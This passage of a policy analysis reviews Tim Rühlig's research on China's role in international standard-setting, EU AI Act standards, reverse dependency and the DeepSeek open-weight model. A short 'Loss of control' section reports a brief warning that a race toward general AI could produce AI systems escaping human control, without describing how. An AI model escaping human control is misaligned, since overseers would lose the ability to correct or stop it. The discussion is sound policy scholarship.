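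The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) presents China's rise as more dramatic than Rühlig does. It describes China as the most active participant in ISO and IEC, with five to 17 times as many leadership positions as before. These multiples look large partly because China started with so few positions. Germany still holds the most ISO secretariats, at 17.1%, according to DIN's *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung*, though China has doubled its share. These numbers still fit Rühlig's 2023 judgement that China had gained a great deal of influence without becoming dominant.

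### Does China adopt international standards itself?

Rühlig also asked whether China adopts at home the standards it helps to write abroad. He cited estimates by the Rhodium Group and BusinessEurope that its adoption rate fell from 69% in 1998 to 21% in 2017, so he doubted the official goal of 85%. Yet the official rate passed 83% at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and China Daily put it at 88.9% a year later.

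The two sets of figures almost certainly measure different things. *China's Evolution in International Standardization* (Gong and Zhang, 2025) gives a rate of 38% by 2001, which is hard to reconcile with 69% three years earlier and a slow decline afterwards. The official rate is the share of international standards that China has adopted as national standards. The falling rate is probably the share of Chinese standards that come from international ones, which drops when China writes more of its own. China could therefore have adopted most of ISO's catalogue while its companies mainly follow purely Chinese standards.

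Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 rules on adopting international standards (*采用国际标准管理办法*), China can adopt a standard either unchanged or with modifications. A foreign product that meets the ISO text may therefore fail the Chinese version.

In 2023 Rühlig saw two possible reasons for China's low adoption of international standards. China might value the international bodies only as instruments of influence, or its standards experts might prefer to write their own documents because this creates more work and secures jobs. In the second case, he thought, the 85% goal could help the leadership overcome the experts' resistance. The adoption of 1,510 international standards in 2025 fits the second explanation better, although officials with a target to meet also have a reason to count as many adoptions as they can.

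### The advice of 2023

Rühlig warned the US commission that opposing all Chinese influence would damage the system and push China to work elsewhere. He recommended continuing to cooperate with China as long as it followed the rules of the international bodies and treated foreign companies fairly in its own committees. If it didn't, he advised Europe and the United States to protest together, in Beijing and at the World Trade Organization.

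To counter lock-in, Rühlig wanted Western infrastructure finance to require or reward the use of international standards. Where none exist, he wanted lenders to work with local partners on a solution that avoids dependence on one supplier. This is probably his best-targeted proposal, because it gives borrowing governments an alternative. But it only works if Western financing is large enough to compete with the $1 trillion China has promised for the Belt and Road.

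For national security, Rühlig suggested a joint register, possibly at NATO, of standards projects with military or intelligence relevance, and more government representatives on standards committees. He also wanted public money for participation in standard-setting and for university courses on standards. He advised funding work on standards that could prevent lock-in, affect several industries, or matter for security, ethics or regulation. These criteria are sensible but broad, since most digital standards would meet at least one of them.

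Finally, Rühlig argues that human rights should become a criterion for standards, at least in strategic fields such as AI. Committees currently consider technical and economic merit. A binding rule would be difficult to pass because they work by consensus and China is a member, so he proposes that the standards bodies commit themselves voluntarily. The Internet Research Task Force, which does long-term research on the internet, already has human rights guidelines.

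Several of these proposals give governments a larger role in the standards system, though Rühlig sees industry's leadership as its strength. He calls this a dilemma. Chinese companies with state support may gain an unfair advantage if Europe and the United States do too little, but doing too much means copying part of China's model or driving China out. He approved when the US government withdrew an order that could have deterred American companies from sitting on committees with sanctioned Chinese companies. If the American companies had stayed away, he reasoned, the committees would have lost relevance and the work might have moved elsewhere.

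China has already begun to build alternatives to the international system. The WLAN Application Alliance, an industry consortium for wireless networks, started in Shenzhen in September 2022, and Rühlig had heard rumours of at least five more. A European standards official told Fuchs that the aim was to keep the international system attractive enough for China to stay. Rühlig gives criteria for where the state should help with funding, but no similar test for how far officials may intervene inside a committee.

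### The ETSI voting rule

The EU faced this dilemma at ETSI, where companies from outside Europe can vote directly. Rühlig explains in his 2023 policy paper that European officials had become alarmed in 2020, when they learned of New IP and discovered that China was already ahead on standards for lithium batteries. In February 2022 the European Commission published a standardisation strategy and proposed to change the law. That summer it asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards on radio equipment, although ETSI would normally have done so.

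Under the amended law, only national standards bodies vote on harmonised standards at ETSI. Unpublished analyses had found that votes were highly concentrated among the 20 largest participating companies, many of them Chinese. Huawei had also led the cybersecurity committee until recently. The rule covers less than 5% of ETSI's work, but its critics fear that it is the first step towards making an international body purely European.

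American companies complained more than Chinese ones. Baron and Pierre Larouche argued in a study that European standard-setting should be based solely on technical expertise. The study's supporters included Apple, Qualcomm and Huawei. The US government also raised the matter with the EU. Rühlig replied that the EU was not targeting Americans, and cited its openness to working with an American standards body on AI. His reply answers a complaint about motives, but the rule still takes votes from both Qualcomm and Huawei.

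Other critics objected to the whole strategy. Patrick Lozada, who joined Webster in the discussion, thought it moved Europe towards a more state-led system, with a new high-level forum to guide the work and more weight for national bodies. Swedish officials worried that it could dismantle the existing system, German officials were divided, and Dutch officials supported the Commission. Rühlig called the strategy a promising first step because private experts would still write the standards.

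Later critics mostly complained that too little had happened. Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics*, found that most member states had produced neither substantive plans nor investment. The EU carried out the most contested part of its strategy, the voting rule that changed how ETSI works, faster than it built up its own expertise, which Rühlig considered most important. The EU may still revise the rule. DIN's members were due to hear in June 2026 about a planned overhaul of the legal framework for European standards (DIN, *Einladung zur Mitgliederversammlung 2026*, 2026).

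### Coordination with the United States

Much of Rühlig's 2023 advice relied on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials that began work in 2021 and had a group for technology standards. He held up its May 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, as a model. There, both sides backed an international standard for charging heavy electric vehicles, while China and Japan were already developing a rival standard. He also credited the council with helping Western governments coordinate before leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

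By September 2024 the council had set up a system for sharing information on standards, chosen priority areas and worked on ways to measure risks from AI, according to Fuchs's slides in the collection by Blind and colleagues. European companies and standards bodies told Fuchs they welcomed the attention but feared a split in the international system. The council's meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 was its last at ministerial level before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The advice had assumed that the American government would want to coordinate with Europe and support international bodies.

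In his slides from September 2024, Rühlig warned of politicisation, fragmentation and a shift of power, and did not call for transatlantic coordination. The slides were a short introduction to the subject, so the omission alone proves little. But from 2024 onwards he gave more space to what Europe could do with its own strengths, including China's dependence on European technology.

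## 2022 to 2026: AI standards, Chinese AI models and European leverage

One of Europe's strengths in AI is that it can write rules that companies elsewhere have to follow, and those rules depend on standards. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or works inside a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act describes these duties in general terms, for instance requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

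In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail in harmonised standards, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) took on the work. The Commission bypassed ETSI, as it had with radio equipment the year before.

The Commission had wanted the standards from JTC 21 by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached the enquiry stage only that October. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because companies still had no standards to follow. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Because the late standards helped to delay the Act's duties, this case supports Rühlig's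 view that harmonised standards are almost equal to legislation, and it is stronger evidence than his own example of radio equipment.

### What the international standards leave out

China is a participating member, with one vote, of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, can adopt SC 42's standards and has already done so for basic AI terminology. China can therefore influence a European AI standard without attending a European meeting. Experts from Chinese companies also join the AI work of CEN and CENELEC through national delegations. In his 2023 testimony, Rühlig did not find this alarming in itself, because the committees work by consensus and European law requires them to include small companies, consumer groups and trade unions.

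SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't satisfy the AI Act. It describes a management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to oversee its use of AI. The organisation largely sets its own objectives and decides which risks matter to it, whereas the Act addresses the harm an individual system could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that sells recruitment software could hold a valid certificate even if the software discriminated against older applicants. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard.

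Rühlig had warned of a related problem. The EU's ethics guidelines for AI had found a wide response abroad, but he argued that they had to become standards to take effect. He added that EU officials "openly admit" they might fail at this because Europe's presence in international AI standardisation was relatively low. In contrast, he described China as highly influential in the ITU's work on AI standards. (The testimony attributes the European work on the AI Act to an ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 21, but the committee he meant is JTC 21.)

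The officials are unnamed, and Rühlig gives no count of European experts in AI committees to compare with his figures for China. Still, ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain what the Act requires, which is the kind of result he feared. More European engineers might not have closed this gap, because SC 42 writes for countries with very different laws, and many of them would have had little reason to accept a standard built around the EU's idea of fundamental rights. The weakness matters less within the single market, where the Act gives European standards legal force whatever SC 42 decides, than in countries that have no AI law of their own and adopt the international standard unchanged.

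European standards officials have kept talking to China. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said AI standardisation was expanding from risk and compliance towards measurable quality and testing methods. The European side also met the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. They discussed possible cooperation on governance and testing, but CEN-CENELEC did not report an agreement.

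Testing is probably the easiest area to agree on, since engineers can agree on how to measure a system's error rate without agreeing on what the system is for. This also limits what such cooperation can achieve, because a good method for testing facial recognition is as useful to a police force tracking a minority as to an airport checking passports. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes genuine Chinese concern about AI ethics alongside the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. It calls engagement critical for the EU but advises great caution about official Chinese statements on ethics.

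### AI in the Digital Power China volumes

Rühlig's research group, Digital Power China, covered AI in each of its three volumes. He did not write any of the AI chapters whose authors are known, so the findings in those chapters are not his.

In the 2022 volume, Fischione, van der Lugt and van der Putten compared AI with the Internet of Things, meaning connected devices such as cameras, meters and household appliances. According to the summary DGAP published, they saw a greater risk of one-sided dependence in connected devices because China had a competitive advantage there. They also warned that if the EU kept its markets open while its companies struggled to compete, it could lose those companies, and Beijing could exploit the resulting dependence. The chapter appeared before ChatGPT and long before Chinese language models had many users in Europe. It was reasonable then to rank the risk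 from AI lower, but that judgment is less certain now that Europeans can download Chinese models.

Rühlig also edited *Europe’s Strategic Technology Autonomy From China* (2023) and wrote its introduction with Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor expert. They propose four steps for judging a dependence. Officials first study who supplies the technology, how critical it is and whether they could replace it. They then identify the European interest at stake, which may be supply, security, values or competitiveness. Next they consider the politics, including whether the supplier's country is an ally and how likely it is to exploit the dependence. Finally, they choose a policy. The steps are useful for AI because they separate problems that a general ban would treat alike. A Chinese chatbot that stores data in China raises security and privacy concerns, while a Chinese model running on a German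 factory's own servers is more a matter of competitiveness.

CHERN counts three cases about AI in the volume. One, by van der Lugt, Raúl Rojas and van der Putten, covers cars that exchange data with other vehicles and with roadside equipment. According to Leiden Asia Centre's *DPC Report*, they found that European carmakers did not yet appear to depend on Chinese suppliers of this technology. They also thought that cooperation could reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies, provided that no Chinese supplier became dominant, the Chinese government had no access to drivers' data, and China developed its standards openly and jointly with others. Although these conditions are demanding, this view of Chinese standards is more hopeful than the one Rühlig's railway examples suggest.

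Another chapter treats AI for urban public security as a threat to European security and values. The third compares AI ethics in the EU and China. Rühlig discussed that subject in DGAP's podcast *Value differences in Europe and China in the field of AI* with van der Lugt and Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a China scholar at Trier University who had also contributed to the volume.

Later research suggests that the concern about surveillance was justified, at least within China. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, writes that AI has allowed the authorities to go from combining data within cities to combining it across provinces and the whole country. The current system is corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and the Party wants AI to do most of the work through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Rühlig had earlier offered only thin evidence on the separate question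 of whether exports of such systems would spread the same practices abroad.

### Reverse dependency

The first two volumes were mainly about Europe's dependence on China. The third, published in May 2024, covered where China depends on Europe, which Rühlig calls reverse dependency. The British and Dutch governments paid for much of the work, so the topic also reflects what officials wanted to know.

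The report argues that Europe cannot reduce its dependence on China far enough to be secure, because nobody is willing to pay what that would cost. Europe should therefore also make sure that China continues to need European technology, so that a conflict would be expensive for Beijing. The report acknowledges that high costs guarantee nothing, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite its economic ties with Europe. But it argues that the Chinese Communist Party still relies on economic growth for its legitimacy, so the prospect of serious losses has a fair chance of influencing its decisions. It describes this approach as the best of several imperfect options, to be pursued alongside de-risking.

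The group examined 12 cases, from chipmaking equipment to space exploration. For each, they asked whether Europe's strength came from research, patents or production, and how much political leverage that strength offered. They also estimated whether Europe could reach each of four levels of ambition within ten years if it adopted the right policies.

| Level of ambition | Aim |
|---|---|
| Threat prevention | Keep technology with military uses from reaching China |
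| Ability to deny | Make it costly for China to act against core European interests |
| Ability to act | Stay ahead of China and shape how a technology develops |
| Curtailment | Limit or freeze China's economic and technological development more broadly |

Curtailment was feasible only in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. The Dutch company ASML and its mostly European suppliers make lithography machines that are almost impossible to replicate. The authors found no comparable chokepoint elsewhere in digital technology. In other areas, Europe's main strength was research, which is harder to withhold than a machine because much of it is published. The authors concluded that supporting European industry and working with partners would achieve more than restrictions.

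These are expert judgements on a colour scale, not measurements. The ten-year estimates assume that Europe adopts the right policies, which is the hardest part. But the result is credible partly because it is modest. The report identifies only one hard chokepoint, and would have identified more if it had been written to flatter its funders.

Two of the cases concern AI, and neither is about large language models. Fischione, van der Lugt and van der Putten studied AI for medical imaging by looking at Philips and Siemens, which both sell MRI scanners in China. In this market AI is part of a machine that hospitals already need, so Europe can be strong without having the best general model. But threatening to withhold medical equipment would be hard to defend, and the report lists ethics among the factors that limit leverage. Greg Walton and Valentin Weber examined European suppliers to China's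 facial recognition apparatus. Europe could ethically cut off these suppliers' sales, but it would have leverage only if it had first helped to build the surveillance.

Martin Catarata and Rühlig wrote the chapter on standard-setting, another of the 12 cases. Rühlig also co-wrote the introduction and the chapter on the energy use of wireless networks.

### The DeepSeek brief

The United States had limited China's access to advanced AI chips, and many observers doubted that a Chinese company could build a leading model without them. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 and said it performed as well as the best American models at much lower cost. *Challenging US Dominance*, an EUISS brief published that July (Bômont and Rühlig, 2025), examined what this meant for Europe.

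Bômont and Rühlig attribute R1's success mainly to efficiency. The model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. Because the rest stay idle, the model can be very large without needing much computation for each answer. Bômont and Rühlig conclude that export controls may slow a country down but also encourage its engineers to work around shortages. They don't conclude that the controls failed. DeepSeek acknowledged using American chips from Nvidia, and it built on published research from Meta and others.

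The brief's diagram of the design gets details wrong. It shows 64 layers with 16 experts each, two of them active at a time. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, describes 61 layers, most of which have 256 experts, with eight selected for each token (a word or part of a word), plus one that is always active. The diagram also gives ChatGPT-4.5 as an example of a conventional design with 96 layers, although OpenAI has never published that model's structure. These errors don't weaken the brief's argument, because only about 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active at once, a smaller share than the diagram suggests.

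R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, adapt them and use them commercially. DeepSeek did not release all its training data or code. Bômont and Rühlig argue that such releases contribute to the "pluralisation" of AI, a growing variety of developers, designs and national strategies. They cite India, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states, but acknowledge that none is close to rivalling the United States or China.

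They also describe the risks. DeepSeek's terms allow it to store user data in China, and South Korea's data protection authority reported that the data of more than a million people had gone there without their consent. Australia, India, Italy and Taiwan banned the service from government devices. Bômont and Rühlig note that worries about surveillance also apply to the United States, given the close ties between its government and American technology companies.

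They write that censorship applies only to the online version, though they expect the model itself to reflect the political conditions in which DeepSeek trained it. The first claim was already doubtful when the brief appeared, because in February 2025 the American company Perplexity had released a version of R1 retrained to remove its censorship of topics sensitive to Beijing. Retraining would have been unnecessary if the restrictions existed only on DeepSeek's website. The error matters in practice because a European company that runs the model on its own servers keeps its data in-house but may still get the Party's account of Taiwan.

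The most original advice concerns "good enough" models, which do a particular job cheaply and well, such as transcribing speech or monitoring machinery, but are not the most advanced. Bômont and Rühlig argue that European industry hesitates to adopt AI because a better model may appear before an application is finished. Once models are good enough for most uses, companies no longer have this reason to wait, and how widely they use the models matters most. Bômont and Rühlig criticise the EU's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 for overlooking efficient use of computing power, and they want more support for industrial experiments.

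Chinese open-weight models have since made the advice both easier and riskier to follow. Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish some of the leading ones, so a European manufacturer that wants a free, capable model may well choose a Chinese one. Such a model creates less lock-in than a railway, because the supplier can't withdraw it once the manufacturer has downloaded it. But the manufacturer still depends on the supplier for the next version, which may not be open. Alibaba, for example, has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen2.5-Max.

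### Loss of control

Bômont and Rühlig also include a short warning about AI safety in the brief. DeepSeek wants to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that approaches or exceeds human cognitive abilities, and they call this ambition the most concerning risk of all. They fear it would intensify the race between the United States and China and encourage the development of unsafe models, and that it could even lead to "AI systems escaping human control". They call for robust multilateral frameworks for AI governance.

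Bômont and Rühlig give this warning only a few sentences and don't explain how a system might escape control or what a framework should require. Their advice to the EU that follows is about ethical and security standards, efficient computing and industrial adoption, so the risk they rank highest gets the least attention. The warning is also in tension with their welcome for pluralisation. Having more developers reduces dependence on any one country but increases the number of parties that would have to agree on safety rules and follow them. Bômont and Rühlig don't discuss this conflict.

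### From protection to leverage

Leverage is central to the March 2026 paper by Rühlig and Alicia García-Herrero. According to EUISS's summary, China's foreign policy now reflects economic weakness at home as much as ambition abroad. Growth is slowing, the population is ageing, the property sector is deep in debt and the government has less money to spend. Beijing has responded with tighter party control, nationalist rhetoric and a drive for self-reliance. Rühlig and García-Herrero argue that China's international power rests less on attraction than on coercion, including through technological lock-in. They conclude that Europe should de-risk faster, strengthen its own assets and deal with Beijing more confidently.

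In 2024, Europe's main goal was to remain indispensable. By 2026, García-Herrero and Rühlig were recommending what they call leverage-based diplomacy, in which Europe uses its economic strengths in dealing with Beijing. Both approaches include de-risking, so only the emphasis has changed.

China's economic weakness does not clearly strengthen Europe's leverage. The 2024 report expected economic costs to restrain the Party because it needs growth. If growth is already fading, further losses could hurt more, which would help Europe. But the same summary describes a leadership that pursues self-reliance even if this distorts the economy further. Such a leadership may accept the losses and replace European suppliers sooner. In the DeepSeek case, Bômont and Rühlig similarly expected tighter American controls to speed up China's search for alternatives. Europe would therefore probably gain most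 by threatening to use this kind of leverage but seldom doing so.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims included coordinating technical standards. The organisation was founded in July 2026, and it offers a partial test of Rühlig's 2023 warning that China would probably set up rival bodies if the existing ones did not accommodate it.

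The existing standards bodies have not shut China out of their work on AI. China votes in SC 42, and JTC 21's chair was in Shanghai for talks with Chinese standards officials in the month the new organisation was founded. China created it despite this accommodation, contrary to what a simple reading of the warning would predict. But the new body's members are governments, whereas Rühlig mainly had industry consortia in mind, and a forum for AI policy need not compete with committees of engineers. It would become a rival if it issued its own AI specifications and its members adopted them instead of SC 42's, or if Chinese companies moved their experts there.
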